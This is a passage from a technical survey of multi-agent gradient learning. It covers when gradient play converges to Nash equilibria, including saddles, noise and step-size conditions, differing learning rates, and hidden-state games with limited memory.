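With $\eta = 0.1$, each round multiplies the part of the displacement in which $x = y$ by 0.75, and the part in which $x = -y$ by 1.05. Players who start at $(0.01, 0)$ are at about $(0.66, -0.66)$ after 100 rounds, and they keep moving away from the equilibrium. They diverge because each overreacts to the other. If player 2 chooses 1, player 1's best reply is −1.5, player 2's best reply to that is 2.25, and so on. A smaller $\eta$ slows the divergence but doesn't prevent it.

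The opposite-sign game changes one sign:

$$f_1 = \tfrac12 x^2 + bxy, \qquad f_2 = \tfrac12 y^2 - bxy, \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & b \\ -b & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are $1 \pm bi$. Their real parts are positive, so $(0,0)$ is stable, and the imaginary parts make the players spiral. Each round multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by

$$(1-\eta)^2 + \eta^2 b^2,$$

which is less than 1 only if $\eta < 2/(1+b^2)$. For $b = 3$ the limit is 0.2. At $\eta = 0.1$ the squared distance falls by 10% a round, and the players complete a turn about every 20 rounds. At exactly 0.2 they stay at the same distance for ever, and at 0.3 the squared distance grows by 30% a round. Either player alone, with the other fixed at 0, could use any step size below 2. The interaction makes the limit ten times tighter.

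The 2019 paper by Chasnov and colleagues also bounds how long convergence takes. Let $s$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of $J$, $\tfrac12(J + J^\top)$, and let $\ell$ be the largest factor by which $J$ can stretch a vector. With step size $s/\ell^2$, players who start within distance $r$ of a stable equilibrium come within $\varepsilon$ of it after at most $2(\ell^2/s^2)\ln(r/\varepsilon)$ rounds, if $r$ is small enough. The opposite-sign game with $b = 3$ has $s = 1$ and $\ell^2 = 10$, so the step size is 0.1. Shrinking the distance a thousandfold then takes 132 rounds, and the bound is 139.

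### Equilibria that gradient play avoids

The equilibrium of the same-sign game with $b = 1.5$ is a strict saddle, which attracts in some directions and repels in others. Gradient play reaches it only from the line $x = y$. Mazumdar and colleagues proved a similar result for other games. If the entries of $J$ are bounded everywhere, and each player uses a fixed step size below a limit that depends on that bound, then the starting points from which gradient play converges to a strict saddle have zero total volume. Players who start at a random point therefore have probability zero of converging to a strict saddle, even if that point is chosen from a tiny ball around it.

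Mazumdar and colleagues proved the same result for noisy gradient estimates that are right on average, provided that the noise has bounded variance and some spread in every direction, and that the steps shrink at a suitable rate. The theorems concern only where a run ends, and a run that starts almost on the line $x = y$ still comes quite close to the equilibrium before it leaves.

Whether missing such an equilibrium hurts the players depends on parts of their costs that gradient play ignores. At $(d, -d)$ in the same-sign game, each player's cost is $-d^2$, so both gain by moving away from the equilibrium. Adding $2y^2$ to player 1's cost and $2x^2$ to player 2's changes neither player's own gradient, so they diverge exactly as before, but each player's cost at $(d, -d)$ is now $+d^2$.

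Mazumdar and colleagues showed that if gradient play converges in a potential game from a random start, it ends at a local minimum of the common function, which is also a local equilibrium. Potential games can also have equilibria at saddles of the common function, but the players almost never reach those. The same-sign game is a potential game whose only equilibrium is at a saddle. Mazumdar and colleagues also found that a noticeable share of randomly generated linear-quadratic games have equilibria that gradient play avoids.

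### Attracting points that are not equilibria

For two players with one number each, write

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix}.$$

The point is stable if $a + d > 0$ and $ad > bc$. It is a local equilibrium if $a > 0$ and $d > 0$. Neither condition implies the other. *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues, 2020) explains the mismatch by splitting $b$ and $c$ into a part that the players share and a part with opposite signs. The shared part works against stability, as in the same-sign game. The opposite part produces rotation, which helps stability and can even hold a player at a point where it could do better by moving alone.

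A zero-sum example is $f_1 = x^2 + 2xy + \tfrac12 y^2$ with $f_2 = -f_1$. At $(0,0)$ the matrix has $a = 2$, $b = 2$, $c = -2$ and $d = -1$. The point attracts because $a + d = 1$ and $ad - bc = 2$ are both positive. But when $x = 0$, player 2's cost is $-\tfrac12 y^2$, so choosing $y = 0$ maximizes its cost.

The table gives the general pattern. Mazumdar and colleagues proved it, and Chasnov and colleagues sharpened it for two-player games in a companion paper on players with several parameters. Here "equilibrium" means a local equilibrium in the interior where every player's own cost curves upwards, and "attracts" applies when the steps are small.

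| Class of game | Does every equilibrium attract? | Is every attracting point an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum | Yes | No |
| Potential | No | Yes |
| General-sum | No | No |

Gradient play may never settle at a point. If each player controls one number, any smooth system of differential equations describes gradient play with tiny steps in some game, because integrating each player's equation over its own variable gives a cost function. Mazumdar and colleagues note that the Van der Pol oscillator, which ends in a limit cycle, describes gradient play in a two-player game, and the chaotic Lorenz system does so in a three-player game.

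### Equilibria in the corners

The eigenvalue test requires that the gradients vanish at the equilibrium. In one-shot games, this happens at equilibria in which every player uses all its actions. A player's payoff is linear in its own action probabilities, so the eigenvalues at such an equilibrium add up to zero, as they did in the three-player game. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) points out that there is then a repelling direction unless all the eigenvalues are purely imaginary. If they are, the players at best circle the equilibrium.

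A deterministic equilibrium is different because it lies in a corner of the permitted range. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the gradients at mutual defection push both players into the corner. An equilibrium where this happens is strict, meaning that each player has exactly one best reply. In *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games*, Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023) summarise earlier work on one-shot games, which found that, for a broad family of learning rules, an equilibrium is stable and attracting if and only if it is strict.

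Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria*, took this analysis to games with a changing state. There can be any number of players with any payoffs, but every player sees the state, and a policy is a table of action probabilities with one row for each state. Going back to returns and the pseudo-gradient $v$, they distinguish three kinds of equilibrium by how strongly $v$ pulls nearby policies $\pi$ back to the equilibrium $\pi^*$:

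- A stable equilibrium satisfies $\langle v(\pi), \pi - \pi^* \rangle < 0$ for all other $\pi$ nearby, so the pull always has some inward component. This is more demanding than the eigenvalue test, which allows players to move away for a while before they return.
- At a second-order stationary equilibrium the pull grows at least in proportion to the distance: $\langle v(\pi), \pi - \pi^* \rangle \le -\mu \lVert \pi - \pi^* \rVert^2$ for some $\mu > 0$.
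- At a strict equilibrium, which is always deterministic, the pull doesn't fade as the players get close: $\langle v(\pi), \pi - \pi^* \rangle \le -\mu \lVert \pi - \pi^* \rVert$.

Every strict equilibrium is second-order stationary, and every second-order stationary one is stable. Giannou and colleagues remark that it is hard to construct an equilibrium that is second-order stationary but not strict. If every player sees the state, there are none. If a player has two equally good actions in some state at an equilibrium, every mixture of the two has the same return while the other players' policies are fixed. The player's gradient then has no component along those mixtures, so the equilibrium is not even stable. In their setting, strict, second-order stationary and stable equilibria are therefore the same, and the theorems cover only strict equilibria.

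This argument fails with hidden state. Suppose we change the payoffs in the two-turn game where a player cannot tell its turns apart, so that playing A once and B once gives a total reward of 10 and anything else gives 0. If the player picks A with probability $p$, its return is $20p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1/2$. The gradient is $40(1/2 - p)$, which points towards that policy. So with hidden state, gradient play can be drawn to a randomised policy, and this one is second-order stationary but not strict.

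### Noise, step sizes and rates

The players in Giannou and colleagues' analysis play one episode of the game, update their policies, and play the next. The step size at episode $n$ is $\gamma/(n+m)^p$, with $p$ above ½ and at most 1. The constant $m$ keeps the early steps small. Each gradient estimate may have a bias that shrinks like $n^{-\ell_b}$ and noise whose standard deviation grows no faster than $n^{\ell_\sigma}$, with

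$$p + \ell_b > 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad p - \ell_\sigma > \tfrac12.$$

Under these conditions, the total bias and the total variance from noise are both finite, while the steps still add up to infinity, so the step sizes don't stop the players short of the equilibrium. Then for any $\delta > 0$, players who start in a certain neighbourhood of the equilibrium converge to it with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if the steps are small enough. This guarantee is for the last iterate, whereas many earlier results cover only the average or best iterate. Convergence is not certain because noise can push the players out of the neighbourhood permanently.

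Players that learn only from their own rewards must also explore, acting completely at random with a small probability $\varepsilon_n$. The variance bound for their gradient estimates is proportional to $1/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the probability of the least likely action, and without exploration $\kappa$ goes to zero near a deterministic equilibrium. Exploration limits the variance to order $1/\varepsilon_n$ but adds a bias of order $\varepsilon_n$. If $\varepsilon_n$ shrinks like $n^{-r}$, the two conditions become $r > 1 - p$ and $r < 2p - 1$. Both can hold only if $p > 2/3$, so the steps must shrink faster than they would with better information.

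How fast the players converge also depends on what they know:

- With exact gradients and a suitable constant step size, the distance shrinks by a constant factor each round.
- With noisy gradients that are right on average and have bounded variance, the expected squared distance falls like $1/n$.
- With rewards only, it falls like $1/\sqrt n$, so halving the distance takes about 16 times as many episodes.

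The last two rates hold for runs that stay near the equilibrium, and they require $p = 1$ and a $\gamma$ that is large enough relative to $1/\mu$. Players who don't know $\mu$ may choose too small a $\gamma$ and converge much more slowly.

Lazy projection, a small change to the update, removes the slow tail. Ordinary gradient play moves the policy back into the permitted range after each step and discards how far outside it had gone. With lazy projection, each player keeps a running total of all its gradient steps and projects only to decide how to play. Near a strict equilibrium, the total drifts further and further beyond the corner of the permitted range where the equilibrium lies, until noise can no longer bring it back. Giannou and colleagues proved that the players then reach the equilibrium exactly, after finitely many episodes, with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

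Giannou and colleagues study "random stopping" games, in which the game ends with some probability after every move. This ends the episode, not the training, which the theorems assume goes on forever. Random stopping amounts to discounting, since a game that continues with probability 0.9 after each move has the same expected return as an endless game with $\gamma = 0.9$. Longer episodes make learning harder. If the chance of ending is at least $\zeta$ at every move, the variance bound is proportional to $1/\zeta^4$, which is $10^8$ for games that last 100 moves on average.

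### Constant step sizes and robust equilibria

Practitioners often keep the step size constant, so the argument that noise fades doesn't apply. In the opposite-sign game with $b = 3$ and $\eta = 0.1$, persistent noise keeps the players' average squared distance from equilibrium at a tenth of the noise variance. With $\eta = 0.01$, this average falls to about 0.005 of the variance, but it never reaches zero. In *Robust Equilibria in Continuous Games*, Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) proved that under persistent noise and a constant step size, the players converge to an interior equilibrium with probability zero. They then asked which equilibria players can still converge to under these conditions.

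To answer this, Lotidis and colleagues first ask which equilibria remain equilibria if the game changes slightly. They measure the change in the players' gradients rather than in their payoffs, because an arbitrarily small change in one player's payoff can destroy any equilibrium if it is steep enough. An equilibrium is robust if it stays an equilibrium in every game whose gradients are close enough to the original ones. This turns out to mean that it lies in a corner of the strategy space and that every feasible move away from it lowers the moving player's payoff at no less than some fixed positive rate. Strict equilibria of one-shot games are the standard example.

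The learning rules in this result have each player add up its gradients and convert the total into a policy by a fixed formula. Lazy projection is one such formula. The softmax formula, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its total, is another. For every rule in the family, players who start near a robust equilibrium converge to it with high probability at a small constant step size, even if they observe only their own payoffs. With softmax the distance shrinks exponentially. (Lotidis and colleagues call softmax learning "entropically regularized". This is not entropy regularisation in the sense of a bonus for random behaviour, and it leaves the equilibria where they are.)

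The lazy total also matters here, as a one-player example adapted from Lotidis and colleagues shows. The player maximises $x$ on the interval from 0 to 1, and its gradient estimate is 3 or −1 with equal chance, which is correct on average. With ordinary projected gradient steps, a player at the optimum $x = 1$ leaves it with probability one half at each step, however long it plays. With the lazy running total, the player eventually stays at 1. For corner equilibria that are not robust, convergence depends on which learning rule in the family is used. Lotidis and colleagues constructed a one-player game in which softmax-type learning reaches the optimum with probability zero and another rule reaches it with probability one.

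Even if a one-shot game has no strict equilibrium, players may still learn to stop using some actions. Boone and Mertikopoulos proved that learning rules of this kind are drawn to a set of actions for each player exactly when any player who deviated from those sets would be worse off. For example, if each player in matching pennies also has a third action that is always worse than the other two, the players learn to drop it, but their strategies may cycle forever in the remaining game.

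### Players who learn at different speeds

So far all players have used the same step size, but independent learners rarely do. Giving player $i$ its own step size $\gamma_i$ multiplies its rows of $J$ by $\gamma_i$. This doesn't move the equilibria, since a zero gradient remains zero, but it changes the path the players follow and can change whether an equilibrium is stable.

Chasnov and colleagues showed in 2020 that when two players each control one number, a stable equilibrium stays stable at any pair of learning rates. Both $a$ and $d$ are positive at the equilibrium, so the weighted sum $\gamma_1 a + \gamma_2 d$ is positive, and the determinant stays positive because it is only multiplied by $\gamma_1\gamma_2$. Attracting points that are not equilibria can become unstable when the rates change. In the zero-sum example above, the weighted sum is $2\gamma_1 - \gamma_2$, so the false equilibrium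 starts to repel once player 2 learns more than twice as fast as player 1.

With more parameters even a true equilibrium can lose its stability. Let player 1 control $x_1$ and $x_2$ and player 2 control $y$, with

$$f_1 = \tfrac12 x_1^2 + 2x_2^2 + x_1 y + 2 x_2 y, \qquad f_2 = \tfrac12 y^2 - 2x_1 y + 4 x_2 y.$$

The only equilibrium is at zero. With equal learning rates and small steps, the players spiral into it, but they spiral away from it if player 2 learns more than about 2.6 times as fast as player 1. Player 1 can cause this by slowing down, which fits the 2019 paper's remark that a player can make a stable equilibrium unstable by choosing to learn more slowly.

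In some games, changing the learning rates cannot change whether an equilibrium attracts. Chasnov and colleagues proved that in two-player zero-sum games, every equilibrium of the kind in the table attracts at any ratio of learning rates. *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games* (Mahesh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies classical matrix theory to much more general rescalings, including ones that mix the players' gradients. In potential games, no such rescaling changes whether an isolated interior equilibrium attracts, so different learning rates cannot make the equilibrium of the same-sign game attract. If the steps are small enough, no such rescaling can destabilise the opposite-sign game either. In other games, a designer who controls all the updates can sometimes make one equilibrium attract and another repel without moving either.

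Even if all the equilibria stay stable, the learning rates can determine which one the players reach. In a game from the 2019 paper, two players each choose a point on a circle. Each wants to be near its own favourite spot and far from the other player, and the game has two stable equilibria. From the same starting points, the players reached different equilibria when their rates were equal and when they differed by a factor of ten. The faster player moves to its best reply and then keeps adjusting as the slower one drifts, so the slower player in effect leads. In another simulation in the paper, four vehicles must cross a circle without colliding. Which equilibrium they reach depends on which vehicle learns slowly, and a slow learner may depart less from its original route.

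### Starting points and hidden states

All the positive results above assume that the players start close enough to the equilibrium. Giannou et al. and Lotidis et al. prove that a suitable neighbourhood exists, but they don't say how large it is. The time bound in the 2019 paper needs a ball around the equilibrium on which the symmetric part of $J$ stays positive definite, and finding that ball requires already knowing the equilibrium. For a training run that starts from random policies, these theorems describe what happens if the run arrives near a stable equilibrium, but not how likely it is to get there.

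Most of these proofs also assume that every player sees the state. Giannou and colleagues rely on the fact that, under this assumption, a stationary point is a Nash equilibrium. Their local argument needs little more than a pull toward the stationary point, smooth returns and controlled noise, so it should carry over to finite-memory policies, but the point that learning reaches may not be a Nash equilibrium. In the original two-turn game, "always A" is not an equilibrium, but it passes the first-order test for a strict one, so it attracts learners as reliably as a true equilibrium would.

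The eigenvalue test applies to any smooth policy, including one with memory, but it needs an isolated equilibrium at finite parameter values, which neural networks seldom have. Many different weights produce the same policy, so $J$ has zero eigenvalues and the test is inconclusive. And if the network's output passes through a softmax, a fully deterministic policy requires infinitely large outputs, so no finite weights can represent the strict equilibria that these theorems favour.

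## Proofs of convergence when players have partial observations

A proof that gradient play reaches equilibrium from any starting point needs a measure of progress that keeps rising, so that the players cannot cycle forever, and a guarantee that progress stops only at equilibria. Some games in which every player sees the state have both. When players have limited memory, progress can stop at points that are not equilibria, and with general payoffs a measure of progress may not exist.

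### Climbing a common function when everyone sees the state

A Markov potential game is a potential game with a changing state. For every player $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i'$, its common function $\Phi$ satisfies

$$\Phi(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi) \;=\; J_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - J_i(\pi).$$

Team games are the simplest case, with the shared return as $\Phi$. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* that the condition applies to returns from the whole game and can't be checked state by state. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails in an opening state that pays nothing. If they match, the game moves to a state that pays player 1 a point, and otherwise to a state that pays player 2 a point. Within each state the payoffs don't depend on the current actions, so every state is trivially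 a potential game. But the whole game is matching pennies, which has no potential function. Conversely, a Markov potential game can contain states that are zero-sum games. Leonardos and colleagues proved that Markov potential games always have an equilibrium in deterministic policies, and that players who follow their own gradients reach an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium in a number of steps polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$.

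Each player's gradient of its own return is also its gradient of $\Phi$, so with small steps, every round of gradient play raises $\Phi$ by at least a constant times the squared distance that the policies move. Since $\Phi$ is bounded, the policies can't keep moving far. In at least one of the first $T$ rounds, they move by no more than about $1/\sqrt{T}$, and at that point they are almost stationary.

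It remains to show that almost stationary policies have a small Nash gap, and for this Zhang and colleagues use a property called gradient dominance. Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the share of (discounted) time that play spends in state $s$, and $\bar Q_i(s,a)$ the return player $i$ can expect if it plays $a$ in $s$ and everybody then follows the current policies. When policies are tables of probabilities,

$$\frac{\partial J_i}{\partial \pi_i(a \mid s)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, d_\pi(s)\, \bar Q_i(s,a).$$

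If a player can improve at all, there is some state in which a different action would be better, and the gradient points towards that action, provided play visits the state. Zhang and colleagues turned this into an inequality. For any deviation $\pi_i'$,

$$J_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - J_i(\pi) \;\le\; \max_s \frac{d_{\pi'}(s)}{d_\pi(s)} \;\cdot\; \max_{\bar\pi_i}\, \langle \bar\pi_i - \pi_i,\; \nabla_{\pi_i} J_i(\pi) \rangle, \qquad \pi' = (\pi_i', \pi_{-i}).$$

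The left side is the gain from deviating. The last factor is the largest first-order improvement, which is zero at a stationary point. The ratio compares how often the deviation and the current policy visit each state, and it can be large. In the two-turn game where two As give a reward of 5 and two Bs give 10, suppose the player can see its own past actions, opens with A 99.9% of the time and always plays A second. Switching to B throughout would gain it about 5, but the first-order improvement is only 0.015, because the player almost never reaches the second turn after a B. The ratio is 1,000, so the right side is 15 and the inequality holds, but learning from this start will be slow.

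Combining the two arguments, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient play with exact gradients finds an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of a Markov potential game within a number of rounds proportional to

$$\frac{|S| \sum_i |A_i|}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A_i|$ the number of player $i$'s actions. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players, but this bound only grows linearly. If players learn from sampled play, the number of samples in their bound grows like $1/\varepsilon^6$, so halving the permitted gap takes 64 times as many.

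### What limited memory breaks

In team games, players still perform gradient ascent on the shared return when the state is hidden. Peshkin and colleagues proved that players with finite memory who each follow their own sampled gradient make exactly the same updates as one central learner following the gradient of the shared return, as long as they all update at the same time. The remaining difficulty is whether they stop at a Nash equilibrium.

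To prove that some of these stopping points are not Nash equilibria, Peshkin and colleagues assume a shared return with two peaks in player 1's parameter. At the lower peak, player 2 cannot improve, and small changes by either player or both reduce the return, but player 1 could gain by jumping to the higher peak. They don't construct a game with such a return, but the two-turn game without memory is an example, with "always A" as the lower peak.

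Another of their theorems says that every strict Nash equilibrium is a local optimum. This is right for a deterministic equilibrium at which each player's gradient pushes it firmly into the corner. For randomised equilibria the proof has a gap, because it checks changes by one player at a time and concludes that the return falls in every direction. Let two players each move twice, choosing A or B without remembering anything. They share a payoff of 2 if each plays one A and one B, 1 if all four moves are the same, −5 if one player plays two As and the other two Bs, and 0 otherwise. If $p$ and $q$ are their probabilities of choosing A, their return is

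$$12\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(q-\tfrac12\right) - 4\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2 - 4\left(q-\tfrac12\right)^2.$$

At $p = q = \tfrac12$ either player lowers the return if it alone changes its probability, so this is a strict equilibrium among memoryless policies. But if both raise their probabilities by $x$, the return rises by $4x^2$. Gradient play moves away from this equilibrium, as it does in the same-sign game.

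### Shared information and finite windows

A player that remembers everything can treat each possible history as a state. Gradient dominance then applies again, so gradient play no longer gets stuck at points that are not Nash equilibria. But there are far too many histories for this to be practical, so researchers look for ways to compress the history without losing much information.

One way is to build on what the players know in common. Sang and Maheshwari set out this approach, which comes from control theory, for games that go on indefinitely:

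1. Divide what each player knows into a common record, which all players have, and a private record.
2. Replace each player with a planner who sees only the common record. The planner doesn't choose an action. It chooses a prescription, a rule that assigns an action to every possible private record. Each of the two rescuers with a left or right signal has four prescriptions: always left, always right, follow the signal, or do the opposite.
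3. Compute the public belief, the probability of each combination of hidden state and private records given the common record. All the planners have the same data, so they all arrive at the same belief.
4. Treat the public belief as the state of a new game between the planners. Everyone sees this state, and each equilibrium of the new game corresponds to an equilibrium of the original.

The new game is fully observed but still impractical to solve. A belief can take infinitely many values, and a player with only two actions and ten possible private records has 1,024 prescriptions. Computing the belief also requires a model of the game.

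The other way is to keep only the last few entries in each record, or some other summary of fixed size. This loses little if old information stops mattering, and the usual condition for that is filter stability. Suppose two observers start with different beliefs about the hidden state, see the same events, and update by Bayes' rule. The filter is stable if their beliefs converge at a guaranteed rate whatever they see. Researchers measure the difference between two beliefs by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event.

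In the tiger problem the filter is not stable. A growl on the left and one on the right cancel out, so two observers who start with beliefs of 90% and 10% that the tiger is on the left return to those beliefs after hearing both. If the tiger instead switches doors with probability 0.2 before each growl, any two beliefs move at least 9% closer at every step. Random changes in the state help the observers forget their initial beliefs, but clear signals can move beliefs further apart. If the tiger never switches doors, a single growl on the left takes beliefs of 1% and 10% to 5% and 39%.

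Sang and Maheshwari assume that such a condition holds for the public belief, with distances after $\ell$ steps of at most $f(\ell)$, and for each player's private belief, with a bound $f_i(\ell)$. If the players find an equilibrium of the game in which everyone uses only the last $\ell$ entries, and then use those policies in the real game, the Nash gap is at most

$$\varepsilon(\ell) = \frac{4\,\bar r}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(f(\ell) + \max_i f_i(\ell)\right),$$

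where $\bar r$ is the largest possible reward. The proof compares a player's best deviation in the real game with its best deviation within the window. A player that uses only the window has slightly wrong beliefs, so at each step it may choose a slightly worse action, and one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from adding up these losses over time. The rest of the error comes from the difference between the returns that the same policies earn in the truncated game and in the real one.

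This guarantee is stronger than an equilibrium among finite-memory policies because the deviating player may use its full history. But it can require long windows. With rewards of at most 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and beliefs that get 9% closer at each step, reducing the error to 1, a tenth of the most any player can earn in total, takes a window of 71 steps. With two possible sounds at each step, there are more than $10^{21}$ such windows.

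The theorem allows any payoffs but gives no method for finding the equilibrium. The truncated game is an ordinary stochastic game with general payoffs, so the hardness results for those games still apply. A learning guarantee again requires assuming that the game has a potential function.

### Potential games with compressed memory

Yang and Doan use both ways of compressing history in potential games with hidden state. After each move, every player sends part of its information to a shared memory. One fixed rule compresses the shared record into an internal state $w$, and another compresses each player's private record into an internal state $l_i$. Each player picks its action from a softmax table with one row for each combination $h = (w, l_i, y_i)$, where $y_i$ is its current observation.

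The players learn by natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient according to how much a change in the parameters changes the policy. For softmax tables the update is simple:

$$\pi_i^{t+1}(u \mid h) \;\propto\; \pi_i^t(u \mid h)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\eta\, A_i^t(h,u)}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Here $A_i^t(h,u)$ is the advantage of action $u$, meaning how much more the player can expect to earn from it than from its average play in situation $h$. All players update at once, and the theorem assumes that they know their advantages exactly. With $N$ players and a suitable step size, Yang and Doan proved that

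$$\frac1T \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathrm{Gap}(\pi^t) \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{N}{aT}} \;+\; \varepsilon_{\mathrm{mem}}.$$

The first term shrinks like one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many. The constant $a$ is the smallest probability that the players' policies give to the best actions in any situation, and $C$ collects the other constants. The second term doesn't shrink with training:

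$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{mem}} = \frac{2\sqrt2\,\phi_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{d^2 + \frac{3MN}{a(1-\gamma)}\,d}.$$

In this formula, $\phi_{\max}$ bounds the potential per step, $1/M$ is the smallest share of time that play spends in any situation, and $d$ is the largest distance between the belief based on the full shared record and the belief based on $w$ alone.

The proof adapts the climbing argument to players with limited memory. Each round raises the potential in proportion to the square of the Nash gap, but wrong beliefs can reduce that gain by up to $2d\phi_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. This loss recurs every round, so more training can't remove the resulting error. The two-turn game shows why the theorem needs this fixed error. A player with no memory has the same belief on both turns, so that belief must be at least ½ away from the truth on one of them. This makes $d$ large, and the theorem therefore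 allows the player to end up at "always A".

If $d$ is zero, the bound matches the known rate for fully observed potential games. With imperfect memory, two players, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\phi_{\max} = 1$, $a = \tfrac12$ and $M = 10$, the compressed and exact beliefs must agree to about one part in a million to bring $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{mem}}$ below 1. The bound is therefore more useful for understanding what the error depends on than for estimating its size in practice. It also applies to the average over the run, so the final policies may be worse.

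Yang and Doan ran tests in three games, in all of which the players share one reward:

- In a tiger game, two players each listen or open a door over ten steps.
- In a broadcast game, two nodes share a channel and score a point whenever exactly one of them transmits.
- In a foraging game, two players search a 4 × 4 grid for one piece of food and can see only one square away.

Yang and Doan used neural networks and a related algorithm, independent trust-region policy optimisation, and gave the players a window of two steps. In the tiger and broadcast games, players with this window earned higher returns than players who used only their current observation, and in the broadcast game the players without a window failed to learn. For the foraging game, Yang and Doan show a single run in which the players coordinate and collect the food.

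These results support the use of memory, but they provide little evidence about the theorem. The tests report returns rather than Nash gaps, and a return could level off at an equilibrium or in a trap. The window also includes the other player's last two observations, so part of the improvement may come from communication. The players always share the same reward, so no test involves a potential game with differing rewards. Memory also doesn't always help. When Peshkin and colleagues gave simulated soccer players controllers with four memory states, the players did not do appreciably better than without memory.

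### Learning without communication

Jordan and Kamgarpour remove the shared memory. Their players see only their own observations, actions and rewards, and never communicate. However, they require decoupled dynamics, meaning that each player has its own hidden state, which depends only on its own actions. The rewards are then the only link between players. This covers two delivery robots that lose points for being in the same place, but not two that can physically block each other.

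With decoupled dynamics, a player learns nothing about the other players' states from its observations, so it doesn't need beliefs about their beliefs. Decoupling also removes the obstacle in the matching-pennies example, where the players jointly determine the next state. If the dynamics are decoupled and the rewards at each step have a common potential, the whole game has a potential too.

The players treat their last $m$ observations and actions as if they were the state. The resulting game is only nearly a potential game, because this window omits earlier observations and actions. Jordan and Kamgarpour assume that each step multiplies the distance between any two beliefs by at most $1-\rho$. In a game of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, a player's gain from changing its policy then differs from the change in a function common to all players by at most $8H^2(1-\rho)^{m-1}$.

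Learning proceeds in rounds. In each round every player keeps its policy fixed for many episodes, apart from occasional random actions for exploration. It estimates from its own data how its windows follow one another and what rewards they bring, and works backwards from the last step to find the best action for each window. Then it moves part of the way there:

$$\pi_i^{k+1} = (1-\eta_k)\,\pi_i^k + \eta_k\,(\text{best action for each window}).$$

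This method is related to gradient play, but each player moves towards the deterministic policy that scores highest under its gradient instead of moving along the gradient. Full steps could fail even in a simple matching game, because two players who have chosen different actions would both switch, and then both switch back.

Jordan and Kamgarpour proved that, with high probability, at least one round produces an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the original game, even against deviations that use the full history. The resources their method needs are quasi-polynomial, growing roughly like $(1/\varepsilon)^{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, which is faster than any polynomial but much slower than an exponential. With logarithms to base 10, this expression is 10 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ten thousand for 0.01 and a billion for 0.001. Earlier methods with guarantees needed shared information or a ready-made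 equilibrium solver, and the resources they needed grew exponentially with the number of players, which Jordan and Kamgarpour's method avoids.

The number of episodes per round is still enormous, because it contains the factor $A^{2m+2}/(\beta^{2m}\varepsilon^{2m+2})$, where $A$ is the number of actions and $\beta$ the smallest probability of any observation. For two actions, $\beta = \varepsilon = 0.1$ and a window of $m = 5$ steps, this factor alone is about $4 \times 10^{25}$. In simulations of a transmission game and a cooperative grid world, the algorithm converged, and longer windows brought the players closer to an equilibrium.

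The theorem also assumes that, during learning, each player already visits reasonably often the windows it would visit under its best deviation. This assumption again concerns the ratio from gradient dominance, and Jordan and Kamgarpour list as a limitation that they know of no concrete class of games in which that ratio is small. The theorem also guarantees that a good round exists but does not identify it, and players who cannot communicate have no obvious way to agree on which round it is.

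### Two-player zero-sum games with hidden information

In poker, the public belief depends on the players' strategies, and there is no potential function. But another argument proves convergence in finite games between two players with opposite interests, if the players have perfect recall, meaning that they remember everything they have seen and done.

The proof starts with a change of variables. For each sequence of a player's own actions, it multiplies the probabilities with which the player chooses them. The player's return is a polynomial in the separate probabilities, but it is linear in these products. In the two-turn game, a player with memory can give any probabilities to the sequences AA, AB, BA and BB, and its return is $5P(AA) + 10P(BB)$. It can move in a straight line from any policy to the best one, and its return rises all the way. A player without memory must choose A with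 the same probability $p$ on both turns, which confines it to a curve with $P(AA) = p^2$ and $P(BB) = (1-p)^2$. It cannot play AA half the time and BB the other half, so it cannot follow the straight line from "always A" to "always B".

Kalogiannis and Farina, in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, call this property hidden concavity and derive gradient dominance from it. The derivation varies one player's policy while the others stay fixed, so it holds for any number of players and any payoffs. With perfect recall and enough exploration, every stationary point is an equilibrium even though the state is hidden. The proof uses the zero-sum assumption to show that the players reach a stationary point.

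Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) proved the earlier of the two convergence results in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*. They add a regulariser of strength $\tau$, such as an entropy bonus, at every decision point, weighted by the probability of reaching it. This weighting lets players estimate their updates from ordinary playthroughs without dividing by tiny probabilities, which would make the estimates very noisy. In each round, the players play one game and update their strategies only at the decision points they reached. The theorem requires players to learn faster at later decision points than at earlier ones, so that the early strategy stays almost constant while the later choices adapt to it.

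With step sizes proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, the best of the first $T$ policies is within about $1/\sqrt T$ of the equilibrium of the regularised game, with high probability. The distance is a Bregman divergence, which behaves like a squared distance. That equilibrium has a Nash gap of order $\tau$ in the original game, so players must make the bonus small to get an accurate answer. Liu and colleagues suggest measuring the Nash gap at intervals to find a good policy, as they did in small card, dice and board games.

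Kalogiannis and Farina's later result, from 2025, covers the last iterate. They use a similar regulariser, and the players take turns to update, one of them learning much faster than the other. To make sure that they visit every decision point, each player sometimes picks one of its decision points at random before the game and plays the actions that lead there. The regulariser then strengthens gradient dominance to

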